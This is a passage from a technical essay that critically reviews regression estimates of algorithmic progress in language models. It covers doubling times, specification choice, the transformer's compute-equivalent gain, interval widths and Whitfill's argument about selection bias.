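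The doubling times follow from the growth rates. Effective data has doubled when e^(g_D × t) equals 2, and the same goes for parameters, so

T_N = ln 2/g_N = ln 2 × α_param/α_year

T_D = ln 2/g_D = ln 2 × β_data/β_year

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which grows at the rate g_N + g_D. Its doubling time is

T_C = ln 2/(g_N + g_D) = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8.

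Ho and colleagues also calculated T_C in a way that is closer to the definition of compute-equivalent gain. They worked out how much the loss falls when a developer doubles training compute and splits it optimally between parameters and data, and then how long algorithmic progress takes to reduce the loss by the same amount. In the preprint, this method gave 8.6 months and the equation above gave 8.4. In the published version, both methods give 6.1 months.

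This agreement is almost automatic. At an optimal split of compute between parameters and data, a 1% increase in either lowers the loss equally, since otherwise the developer would do better to shift compute from one to the other. The effect of algorithmic progress therefore depends only on the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Real models are often far from an optimal split, and in this dataset the ratio of parameters to tokens spans more than five orders of magnitude. For a model with plenty of text but too few parameters, progress in using data lowers the loss by less than T_C suggests.

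### Choosing among 90 specifications

Because there are many reasonable ways to write such a formula, Ho and colleagues compared 15, each with six strengths of a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, giving 90 specifications. They scored each one by leave-one-out cross-validation, which Erdil and Besiroglu had also used to choose their priors. The score is the average squared error in predicting the loss of the model left out. A formula that is too flexible scores badly because it has fitted the noise in the data.

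The table gives the scores of six formulas, each at its best penalty strength. All six allow different starting levels (A and B) for the three benchmarks.

| Formula | Error, preprint | Error, published |
|---|---|---|
| One rate of progress for all benchmarks (model 7) | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| A separate rate for each benchmark (model 10) | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| Progress in data only (model 8) | 0.0487 | 0.0467 |
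| Progress in parameters only (model 9) | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| Separate exponents for transformers (model 13) | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| No algorithmic progress (model 16) | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

An error of 0.0486 means the predicted loss is typically off by 0.22, or about 25% in perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the formula's prediction for any one model is typically off by about two years of progress. It still predicts much better than a formula that leaves out algorithmic progress, and it explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores.

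Ho and colleagues chose model 7, although model 10 scored slightly better. In the preprint this was an easy decision, because the scores differed by only 0.0001 and model 7 has fewer coefficients (two fewer according to the text, four according to the formulas). Model 7 also gives a single rate of progress, while model 10 gives one for each benchmark.

The choice of model 7 is harder to defend with the corrected data. Model 10's error is now about 10% lower than model 7's, and model 7 ranks only 11th of the 15 formulas. Ho and colleagues still describe the two as performing essentially equally well. Getting a single, interpretable rate is a fair reason to keep model 7, but model 10's better score suggests that progress ran at different speeds on the three benchmarks.

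Model 13 also moved up, to second place. It uses separate scaling exponents for transformers, so their advantage can change with the size of the training run. The published text still describes model 7 as outperforming model 13, which was true only of the preprint's data.

Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct formula for estimating a compute doubling time, with total compute in place of N and D, and got doubling times of one to five months. They rejected it partly because it treats parameters and data as interchangeable, so that a model with a single parameter would do as well as one with a trillion, given enough text. They also argue that its loss changes with scale in an unrealistic way, which pushes the fit towards a tiny exponent (0.004). With an exponent that small, extra compute barely reduces the loss, so even a modest yearly improvement looks like a huge gain in efficiency.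 In the preprint, the formula did very badly in cross-validation, with an error of 0.72. They still call it far worse than all the others in the published text, but the error in the published table is 0.055, which is worse than model 7's and better than that of the formula with no progress.

### From coefficients to eight months

| Coefficient | What it measures | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
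| α_year | Yearly fall in the parameter penalty | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| α_param | Effect of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| β_year | Yearly fall in the data penalty | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| β_data | Effect of more data | 0.040 | 0.030 |

With the preprint's coefficients, doubling the number of parameters lowers the parameter penalty by 4.6%, and a year of progress lowers it by 0.4%. Doubling the data lowers the data penalty by 2.7%, and a year of progress lowers it by 3.5%. So a year is worth 1.3 doublings of the data, but less than a tenth of a doubling of the parameters. The doubling times are

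T_N = 0.693 × 0.068/0.004 ≈ 11.8 years

T_D = 0.693 × 0.040/0.036 ≈ 0.77 years, or 9.2 months

T_C = 1/(1/11.8 + 1/0.77) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

The preprint's figure is 8.4 months because Ho and colleagues reported the median of 100 bootstrap runs instead of the best-fit value. The published coefficients give 6.6 months, and the published median is 6.1.

The published headline figure is nevertheless about eight months. It fits a second estimate of 7.5 months, which pools the results of 13 formulas and has a much wider interval. The preprint's pooled estimate was 7.8 months. (The published chart swaps the labels of the 6.1-month and 7.5-month estimates.) The published eight-month figure is therefore an average over formulas, while the paper's preferred formula gives a rate closer to fourfold a year.

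The fixed-threshold method gives slower rates on the revised data. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, while the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later transformer, halved every 16.6 months. Each figure comes from only a handful of models, but both are outside the 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months for the preferred formula.

### Tokenization, context and repeated data

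Perplexities from different papers are not perfectly comparable, so Ho and colleagues reran the regression with several changes to see whether this mattered. The table gives the median doubling times in months.

| Version of the regression | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| With a minimum loss, E | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| With a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
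| All models, allowing for correlation within papers | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Data counted once per pass | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Data counted once per pass, unknown counts set to one | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Repeated passes counted at a discount | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Repeated passes at a discount, unknown counts set to one | 9.2 | 5.8 |

The vocabulary term accounts for tokenization, the way a model splits text into tokens. Perplexity is an average per token, so the same model scores better if its tokens are shorter and easier to guess. Switching from whole words to pieces of words can lower perplexity by about 30% with no other change, equivalent to more than three years of algorithmic progress. If every later model had benefited from such a switch, the switch would explain about a third of the measured trend. But most models on a given benchmark use vocabularies of similar size, which is probably why the extra term changes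 so little.

Other details of testing can each change results by about 10%. They include the stride, which is how far a tester moves the window of text between predictions, and the clean-up of odd spacing and symbols in WikiText. Ho and colleagues argue that such changes can't add up to 10% every year. That seems right, because they would distort the trend only if researchers steadily adopted more favorable procedures.

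Context length, the number of earlier tokens a model can use when it makes a prediction, is a more serious problem. More context makes text easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. They count the ability to handle long contexts as algorithmic progress, which is reasonable, but longer contexts also require extra operations that the 6ND rule leaves out. Their estimates may therefore overstate how much compute better algorithms saved.

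The published version also checks whether the models had trained on text from the benchmark. About 85% had trained on its training text but not its test text, 2% on neither, and the remaining 13% or so on the test text itself. Fitting only the 85% gives an estimate of 5.7 months, so contamination doesn't seem to drive the result.

The estimated doubling time depends most on how repeated data is treated. Some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes through a small training set, so a model can process hundreds of times more text than its training set contains. The median doubling time ranges from 1.7 to 9.2 months depending on how the passes are counted. Counting every pass, and assuming one pass where the number is unknown, gives a published interval of −7.3 to 20.2 months, which is compatible with no progress. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues call the results broadly consistent because the intervals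 overlap, but intervals this wide would overlap with almost any other estimate.

The preprint's checks on vocabulary, minimum loss and correlation tested the formula, and none of them moved the estimate by more than half a month. Correcting errors in the data moved it by more than two months.

### Why the progress appears in the data term

Data accounts for 94% of the growth in effective compute in the preprint's fit and all of it in the published fit, where effective parameters shrink slightly each year. In the ImageNet regression, by contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu found clear progress in the compute term and none they could distinguish from zero in the data term.

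The two formulas classify progress differently, so their results don't show that image researchers learned to save compute while language researchers learned to save data. The ImageNet formula has terms for compute and data, while the language formula has terms for parameters (N) and data (D). Suppose a new training method reaches the same score with half as many passes through the same training set. In the ImageNet formula, this halves compute, so it counts as compute-saving progress. The language formula doesn't count the saving, because neither N nor D has changed.

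Conversely, if developers learn to improve a language model with more passes over its training data, the model gets a better score with the same N and D. The regression treats this as algorithmic progress, even though the model used more compute. The ImageNet formula would count the extra passes as extra compute.

Part of the data effect could be real. Ho and colleagues point out that their formula can't separate better use of data from better data. Cleaner text, or text more like the test data, lowers the loss at the same D. They cite a replication of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% a year, that change equals nearly four years of progress.

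However, the evidence that any of the progress came from using data more efficiently is weak. In the preprint, the 95% intervals for α_year (−0.058 to 0.032) and β_year (−0.002 to 0.080) both include zero. Bootstrap runs with a high value for one tend to have a low value for the other. Their sum was positive in about 95% of 1,000 runs, so the regression provides fairly strong evidence of progress but little evidence of how to divide it between the two terms. Model size and training data both grew while methods improved, and Epoch AI lists this joint growth among the study's main limitations.

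The cross-validation scores support the same conclusion. Formulas with progress only in data or only in parameters predict about as well as model 7. On the published data, the parameters-only formula does slightly better than both model 7 and the data-only formula.

Counting every pass through the data makes the split between data and parameters absurd. The published coefficients for that version imply that effective data grew almost 50-fold a year while each parameter became about 40% less useful. These figures make sense only as two errors that partly cancel each other.

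This uncertainty also affects the doubling time, because the data penalty responds less to scale than the parameter penalty does. With the preprint's exponents and the sum of the two yearly rates held at 0.040, effective compute doubles every 8.3 months if the whole sum is assigned to data and every 14 months if it is assigned to parameters. A real refit would also change the exponents, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the split matters.

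The estimate of β_data is another reason for caution, since T_D is proportional to it. Whitfill notes that this exponent is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays fixed, but 0.04 in the regression. If 0.37 were right and β_year stayed at 0.036, effective data would double every seven years instead of every nine months.

That is an extreme reading, and Whitfill calls the implied ninefold overstatement a first-pass estimate. Refitting with a larger exponent would change β_year. The two exponents also belong to different formulas, because the experimental one applies only to the part of the loss above E. Ho and colleagues explain the gap differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over much of that range, scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. They think leaving out E explains little of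 the gap, because the exponents stayed small when they put it back. But that fit set E to almost zero, so it provides little evidence about how a realistic value would affect the exponents.

### The gain from the transformer

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the only innovation whose gain Ho and colleagues estimated from the regression. It replaced recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. The most common was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The dataset has 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent.

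Ho and colleagues added one coefficient, which multiplies both penalties by the same factor if the model is a transformer. The factor lowers the loss by 4.6% in the preprint, with an interval of 3.0% to 7.0%, and by 5.4% in the published version.

To turn this into a compute-equivalent gain, they predicted the loss of a transformer and of a non-transformer with the same N and D. They then reduced the transformer's N and D until the two losses matched, and compared its compute before and after. A 5% difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute because the fitted curves are very flat. With the preprint's coefficients, halving both parameters and data cuts compute by a factor of four and raises the loss by about 4% (if the two penalties are equal). An advantage of 4.6% is therefore equivalent to more than a fourfold increase in compute.

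For a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the preprint's median is a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The published version's median is 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Either gain equals nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate, or about a fifth of the algorithmic progress Ho and colleagues estimate has occurred since 2014.

The estimated gain hardly depends on scale. At 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the compute, it is still 6.6-fold in the preprint and 8.4-fold in the published version. The formula nearly guarantees this, because it gives every transformer the same percentage advantage. Gundlach and colleagues later trained both kinds of network and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Ho and colleagues also did not control for context length, and transformers probably have a larger advantage on long texts.

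Hernandez and Brown's figure for translation was much higher, at 61-fold. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of about 60-fold to Ho and colleagues, who only quote the translation result.) Hernandez and Brown compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 system, so their figure includes three years of other improvements. The regression accounts for such improvements separately, through a yearly trend, so its estimate covers only what the transformer adds. At one doubling every 8.4 months, three years of ordinary progress is a 20-fold gain, which leaves about a factor of three for the transformer. That is at the very bottom of the regression's interval, though translation is a different task and may have had a different trend.

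Oddly, the remaining yearly trend is faster in this version of the regression. It should be slower, because a separate coefficient now captures the transformer's effect. The preprint's coefficients imply that everything else doubled effective compute every 5.7 months, compared with 8.7 months without the transformer coefficient, and the published ones imply 3.4 months, compared with 6.6. In both cases α_year becomes clearly negative and β_data shrinks. This looks like another case of coefficients trading off against each other, and it makes the transformer's gain less certain than its interval suggests.

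In the preprint, a fit to the non-transformers alone gave a doubling time of 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that methods got worse, so the fit is consistent with both rapid progress and decline, and it doesn't show whether progress was fast without transformers.

### Testing for a change of pace

The formula uses a constant rate, but Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate changed once during the period. They ran a separate test for each cutoff year from 2016 to 2020, adding a variable that is 0 for models published before the start of that year and 1 for later ones. This allows the doubling time to differ before and after the cutoff.

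In each case the median doubling time was shorter after the cutoff than before. The difference was large only for 2017 and marginal for the other years. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and add that the test has too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

The 2017 result is hard to interpret. It coincides with the publication of the transformer, so a real acceleration would not be surprising. But there is little data from before 2017, so the earlier rate is poorly known. With five cutoffs, one may also stand out by chance. A lasting acceleration in 2017 should also show up fairly clearly with a 2018 cutoff, but it doesn't.

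The test is more useful against the idea that progress slowed after the transformer arrived. With a cutoff of 2018, progress is, if anything, slightly faster in the later period. Ho and colleagues therefore attribute algorithms' shrinking share of recent performance gains to faster growth in compute rather than a shortage of new ideas.

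## Why the intervals are wide, and the bias they leave out

The interval for image classifiers runs from 4 to 25 months, and the published interval for language models runs from about 2 to 22 months. Both are wide partly because there are few models and partly because of the arithmetic of doubling times. Neither interval covers the bias that arises if laboratories with better algorithms tend to use more compute than their rivals, or less. In that case both regressions give the wrong rate, however many models they include.

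### Dividing by a noisy number

Doubling time is inversely proportional to the yearly trend, so lowering the trend changes the doubling time more than raising it by the same amount. In the ImageNet regression, with the effect of compute held fixed, raising the trend by two standard errors would shorten the doubling time from 8 months to 5, while lowering it by two would lengthen the doubling time to 19 months. At three and a half standard errors below the estimate, the trend is nearly zero and the doubling time is about 70 years.

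The average that Erdil and Besiroglu reported is therefore a poor summary, since a single bootstrap run with a trend near zero can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues used the median, which one extreme run barely moves.

If the trend drops below zero, the doubling time jumps from a huge positive number to a huge negative one, and intervals for the doubling time stop making sense. This happened when Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to only the non-transformers, roughly half the data. The published 90% interval for that fit is −11.7 to 8.0 months. Read as an ordinary range, it would allow efficiency to double or halve in a month, but not to double in a year. It would also exclude no progress, which corresponds to an infinite doubling time. Ho and colleagues call these estimates extremely noisy and don't rely on them.

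Yearly rates avoid most of this problem. They invert the ratio to α_year/α_compute, so the denominator is the effect of compute, which is safely above zero. No progress is then a rate of zero, in the middle of the scale.

### Several good fits

The likelihood measures how well each set of coefficients explains the data. The usual way to get a standard error is to calculate how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of its peak. A sharper peak means a more precise estimate. This method works if there is only one peak.

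Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset was too small and too poor in quality to pin down the formula's coefficients, so sets of coefficients that were far apart often fitted the accuracies about equally well. Standard errors calculated from how sharply the fit worsens around one set don't reflect how far away the other sets are, and Erdil and Besiroglu describe these errors as unreliable and inconsistent.

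Erdil and Besiroglu used the bootstrap instead. Depending on the formula, a different peak was highest in 2% to 5% of the runs. Those few runs greatly inflated the standard errors, so they also reported the range that contained most of the runs. They write that their priors were enough to stop the jumping between peaks, but they still describe the resulting distributions as highly skewed and having more than one peak.

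A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the runs at each end, so a small change in a share of 2% to 5% can change the interval's width. If a distant peak is the highest in 2% of the runs, and those runs all fall on the same side, the interval leaves them out, but at 4% it widens to include some of them.

The bootstrap also handles the ratio correctly, because each run calculates a doubling time from coefficients estimated together. Errors in α_compute and α_year are related, so combining the worst value of each from different runs would give a misleading range.

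### Separating time from compute

More models would narrow the intervals, but only if their compute did not simply rise with their publication date. Developers have used more compute nearly every year, so a new classifier usually differs from an old one in both its methods and its compute. If every developer's compute doubled exactly every six months, the average pace that Ho and colleagues cite for deep learning, the regression could not separate the effects of the two at all. The logarithm of compute would rise by 1.386 a year, and the compute score in the ImageNet formula would rise by 1.386 × α_compute + α_year. The regression could estimate this total, but many pairs of coefficients would produce it.

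| Effect of compute (α_compute) | Yearly trend (α_year) | Yearly rise in the score | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.234 | 0.37 | 3.6 months |
| 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.37 | 8.1 months |
| 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.37 | 17.5 months |

All three values of α_compute are well inside its published interval of 0.075 to 0.229, and the corresponding doubling times cover much of their published range. A moderate error in the estimated effect of compute is therefore enough to explain most of the width of that range. If the regression underestimates the effect of compute, it attributes the rest to the yearly trend, and both errors shorten the estimated doubling time.

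The regression works only because developers in the same year use very different amounts of compute. Comparing two classifiers from 2019 that used different amounts of compute helps to estimate the effect of compute, while comparing one from 2015 with one from 2020 that used the same amount helps to estimate the effect of time. The estimate therefore depends heavily on comparisons between developers who were working at the same time, and any systematic difference between those developers will distort it.

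### The two trends in the language regression

The language regression also has to divide progress between two yearly trends, α_year for parameters and β_year for data, whose errors are negatively correlated. In the published version, as in the preprint, neither trend is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 90% interval for α_year is −0.032 to 0.017. The 90% interval for β_year is 0.017 to 0.082, which excludes zero. However, the β_year estimate is 0.038 with a standard error of 0.022, which falls slightly short of the stricter 5% threshold.

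The sum of the two trends is easier to estimate because their errors are negatively correlated and partly cancel. It was again positive in about 95% of bootstrap runs. With the same standard errors but no correlation, it would be positive in only about 89% of runs, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

Runs in which α_year and β_year have a negative sum can still imply progress, because each trend is divided by its own exponent and the data exponent is smaller. For example, if α_year is −0.050 and β_year is 0.045, the published exponents imply that effective parameters shrink at a rate of 0.6 a year and effective data grows at a rate of 1.5. Effective compute then doubles about every nine months.

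In Epoch AI's 2026 essay on software progress, Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters but left the overall rate much more stable, which is consistent with the bootstrap results.

### The preprint and the published version

The two versions of the language study report several intervals, and inconsistent labels make them hard to compare. The pooled rows combine the results of several formulas.

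| Doubling time in months | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred formula, 90% interval | not given | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Preferred formula, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Pooled formulas, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled formulas, 90% interval | not given | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| Pooled formulas, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

The published abstract gives "around 2 to 22 months" as a 90% interval, but the main text gives the same interval as 1.7 to 22.5 months and labels it 95%. An appendix on the data review gives 0.9 to 24.6 months for the pooled formulas, on the same basis as the preprint's 95% intervals, so the abstract's label must be the right one.

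The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for one formula, while the published abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for 13 formulas, so the wider range doesn't by itself mean that the corrected data was far noisier. For the preferred formula, the 95% interval widened almost entirely at the fast end, which moved from 4.5 months to 2.4.

The pooled interval is wider at both ends in the published version than in the preprint, partly because Ho and colleagues changed how they pooled. In the preprint, they combined the ten best pairs of formula and penalty strength, so the same formula could appear several times. In the published version, they used each formula once, with its best penalty strength, to better reflect how much the formulas disagree. The published interval seems to represent the uncertainty better, since nobody knows which formula is right. It also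 shows that the choice of formula adds a lot of uncertainty that the preprint's headline interval left out.

Epoch AI also mentions that Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, which did not change the numbers much.

### What the width means

A doubling time of 2 months means a 64-fold gain each year, and one of 22 months means a 1.5-fold gain. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be about 30-fold at the slower rate and 2⁵⁴-fold, or more than 10¹⁶, at the faster rate.

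The fast end is absurd, because it implies that a 2014 model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP would have needed only about 55 operations to train with 2023 methods, too few to process a single word. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the fastest values and report them for transparency. The fast end of the true 95% interval is even more extreme, since a doubling time of 0.9 months is a gain of about 10,000-fold every year.

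The interval therefore contains the rates that are consistent with this dataset and these formulas alone. It is wider than the range of plausible rates because basic facts about neural networks rule out much of the fast end.

The slow end of the range is harder to rule out. Over nine years, Moore's law would give a 23-fold gain, only slightly less than the 30-fold gain from algorithms at 22 months per doubling. The pooled 95% interval extends to 24.6 months and the ImageNet one to 25.4, so both include the 24-month doubling time of Moore's law. Algorithms probably improved faster than chips, but this is less certain than the central estimates suggest. For language models, the conclusion depends on trusting the preferred formula, whose interval ends at 14.8 months.

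In Epoch AI's essay, Ho attributes such wide intervals mainly to a lack of good data. Estimating progress requires each model's release date, an estimate of its training compute and its score on a measure researchers have used for many years. Developers often don't disclose the compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

### When compute depends on the quality of the algorithms

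All of these intervals come from resampling the same models. They show how much the estimates would vary with another sample of the same kind. If the original sample is biased, the resamples are biased too. In August 2025, Whitfill argued that there is good reason to suspect such a bias, because developers do not choose their compute at random.

The language regression assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms. This would do little harm if the differences between laboratories were unrelated to compute, since they would then only add noise. But Whitfill points out that a laboratory can observe the quality of its algorithms, for instance in small experiments, before deciding how much compute to use for a large training run. Its decision then depends on algorithm quality, which is missing from the regression's data.

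To keep the algebra short, Whitfill considers models with so many parameters that only data limits them, and sets the minimum loss to zero. The loss then follows

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

D is the size of the training set and t is the date. The new term, ε, is how far a laboratory's data efficiency is above or below that year's average, on a logarithmic scale. The regression omits ε. It is meant to estimate g = β_year/β, the yearly growth rate of effective data.

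If laboratories with more data also have better algorithms, the regression attributes the lower loss from both to data alone, so its estimate of β is too high. Datasets grow every year, and with an inflated β this growth accounts for too much of the fall in loss over time, which leaves too little for the yearly trend. The estimate of g is therefore too low, because its numerator (the yearly trend) is too small and its denominator (β) is too large. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data than their rivals, both errors reverse, and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

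Whitfill proves this for large samples:

sign of the bias in β_year/β = −sign of Cov(ln D, ε)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Three of the theorem's conditions are hard to dispute: datasets have grown over time, more data helps, and algorithms have improved. The last condition is more technical:

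Cov(ln D, ε) > −Var(ln D, after removing its time trend)

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The condition limits how strongly large datasets can be associated with bad algorithms. If the condition failed, the regression would estimate that more data has no effect or makes models worse.

The proof also gives the size of the bias, which one can write as

estimated g = (g − k × s)/(1 + k)

Here s is the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size, and k is the average increase in ε for each unit increase in ln D across laboratories in the same year. If k is zero, the estimate is correct. Otherwise, a larger sample does not help, because neither k nor s depends on the number of models.

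### The simulation

To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill simulated it with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the language study. The simulation used a β of 0.37 and a true growth rate of 45% a year for effective data, about half the study's estimate. Whitfill then gave each model a random value of ε, calculated its loss, and ran the regression without ε, repeating this 1,000 times for each level of correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size, from −1 to 1.

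The regression would estimate a true rate of 45% a year as 16.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and as 93% if it is −0.5. These rates are logarithmic, so the true doubling time for effective data is 18 months, but the regression would give 50 months in the first case and 9 in the second.

The second case looks a lot like the real study, whose preprint coefficients imply that effective data grew by 90% a year. The regression could therefore have produced its result even if true progress was half as fast, provided better laboratories used somewhat less data than their rivals.

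Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much algorithms differ between laboratories in the same year. The spread used in the simulation, half of the average progress since the reference year, is a guess. Still, the relationship between algorithms and data does not have to be very strong to cause a large bias. The two results match the formula above if s is about 0.95 and k is about 0.25 or −0.25. A k of 0.25 hides almost two-thirds of the progress, even though it means that a laboratory with twice as much data as its contemporaries is only about 19% more efficient at using it.

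### Which way the bias goes

Whitfill leaves open whether the bias makes the published estimates of progress too slow or too fast. They would be too slow if the companies with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, which may be the case because the two require overlapping engineering skills. They would be too fast if companies with better algorithms use less data, which may happen because they need less. For example, if Anthropic could release a better model than xAI with a modest dataset, and cared only about being ahead, it would have no reason to pay for a larger one.

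The models in the language study give more reasons to expect a negative correlation. Many come from academic papers, where a small model usually gets published because its method is new or works unusually well, while a very large model can be worth publishing for its size alone. The type of training text also matters. Early models often trained only on the benchmark's own training text, which is small but very similar to the test. Some of the first models trained on large web datasets, including GPT-2, came before it was common to include Wikipedia, so Ho and colleagues expect them to score worse on the Wikipedia benchmarks. In the regression, this would look like inefficient use of a lot of data.

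This second effect is probably small, since the doubling time hardly changed when Ho and colleagues kept only models trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text. The effect of academic publication is harder to check, because the dataset has no measure of how good each method was for its time.

### The dispute over the exponent

Whitfill argues that the bias might be large because the exponent β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but 0.04 in the language study's preprint. The ratio of these exponents gives the first-pass estimate that progress looks nine times too fast. With the published exponent of 0.030, the factor would be twelve.

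Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection, and the theorem's algebra suggests that they do. The estimated exponent equals β × (1 + k), so selection could shrink it from 0.37 to 0.04 only if k were about −0.89. This value implies that a laboratory with ten times more data than its contemporaries would be almost eight times less efficient at using it, which is hard to believe.

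Such a strong correlation would also have inflated β_year, and the factor of nine doesn't include that effect. With both coefficients corrected, the true growth rate g would be negative if datasets had grown by more than about 12% a year. A negative g would mean that algorithms were getting worse throughout a period that included the invention of the transformer. Selection may therefore explain part of the gap between the exponents, but it can't plausibly explain most of it.

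Ho and colleagues' explanation is that very different exponents produce similar slopes over the range of their data, 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP. The scaling law with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants provides a way to check this. If developers always split their compute well between parameters and data, the formula gives a loss of 3.79 at the bottom of that range and 2.14 at the top. A single power law through those two points has a compute exponent of about 0.056. The preprint's coefficients imply an exponent of about 0.027 when parameters and data grow together.

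On this comparison, the regression understates the effect of compute by a factor of two. The exponent of 0.37 looks much larger because it leaves out the minimum loss, E, which doesn't shrink and makes up between 50% and 85% of the total loss over this range. Ho and colleagues therefore seem to be right that the exponents are less contradictory than they look, but they give little weight to the missing E, which explains most of the difference in this calculation.

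A factor of two still matters because, if the yearly fall in loss were correct, it would lengthen the preprint's halving time from 8.4 months to about 17. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different text and only transformers, and few of the models in the dataset split their compute well. Still, 17 months roughly agrees with the published fixed-threshold results of 11.7 and 16.6 months, which don't depend on a fitted exponent. Progress nine times slower than the headline estimate would mean a halving every six years, far from either result.

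### Ho's response

In Epoch AI's essay, Ho accepts the criticism, writing that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories is clearly false and calling Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also repeats that the error could be a factor of nine, but doesn't mention the objections above.

Ho still thinks that software efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because different methods all give fast rates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the language-model estimates he compares are observational, and Whitfill argues that the same problem affects almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from such data. One of these estimates is a later one by Whitfill and two co-authors, which Epoch AI lists as 3-fold a year with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 40-fold. Its central value is about the same as in the study Whitfill criticized.

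Epoch AI makes a better argument in the essay by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They used the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. From the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's older models, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. All the models come from one company, so differences between laboratories can't affect this result. But the comparison uses only one pair of models, and the newer one may have benefited from training data that resembles the test.

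Ho's best guess is now 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This guess also counts post-training, so it does not correct the eight-month estimate. He adds that it might change from day to day.

### Experiments, model families and instruments

Whitfill suggests two ways to avoid the bias. The first is an experiment in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. If they train every algorithm at each of several sizes, nobody's choice of compute can depend on how good the algorithm is, and the covariance in the theorem is zero by design. Hoffmann and colleagues did half of this when they trained one kind of model at many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues came closer to the full design by training both old and new algorithms, and found that some gains depend on the size of the training run, which neither Epoch AI regression allows for.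 The drawback is that experimenters can rarely afford training runs anywhere near the size of the largest commercial ones.

A less demanding option also follows from Whitfill's equation. If an experiment measures the effect of data, the regression only has to estimate the yearly trend. That estimate would be unbiased because ε, a laboratory's distance from the trend, is by definition unrelated to the date. The difficulty is finding one exponent that suits both recurrent networks and transformers.

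*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does something similar without new experiments. It estimates the effect of compute within families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with broadly the same methods, so differences between laboratories have little effect on the estimate. But the main analysis has only three families with around five models each, which makes the estimated effect of compute very uncertain. Epoch AI lists the resulting rate as 6-fold a year, with intervals ranging from 2-fold to 50-fold across the families.

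The same study also fitted a single slope to all models with known compute. This uses much more data, but the slope comes out too steep because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that this lowers the estimated rate of progress. One version gives 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 4.8, and another gives 2.7-fold, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. The first interval is far narrower than those from the model families, but its precision is misleading because the method is biased.

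Whitfill's second suggestion is to use an instrument, a standard tool in economics. Here, an instrument would be something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses but has no other connection to the quality of its algorithms. Researchers would then use only the variation in compute that the instrument explains.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this tool to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. Companies that pay high wages relative to the price of compute might use more compute per researcher because it is cheaper. But an increase in researchers' productivity could by itself raise both their wages and their use of compute. The study therefore uses the local wage level for skilled workers as an instrument for the ratio of wages to compute prices. This works only if local wages are closely related to that ratio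 and don't affect the use of compute in any other way.

A similar instrument for training compute is hard to find. Export controls on chips reduce the compute available to some laboratories, but scarcity may also push those laboratories to develop more efficient algorithms, which would violate the second condition. An unexpected delay in building a data center would be a better instrument, but to estimate a rate of progress, researchers would need many such delays, along with the training compute and test scores of the affected models.

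## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

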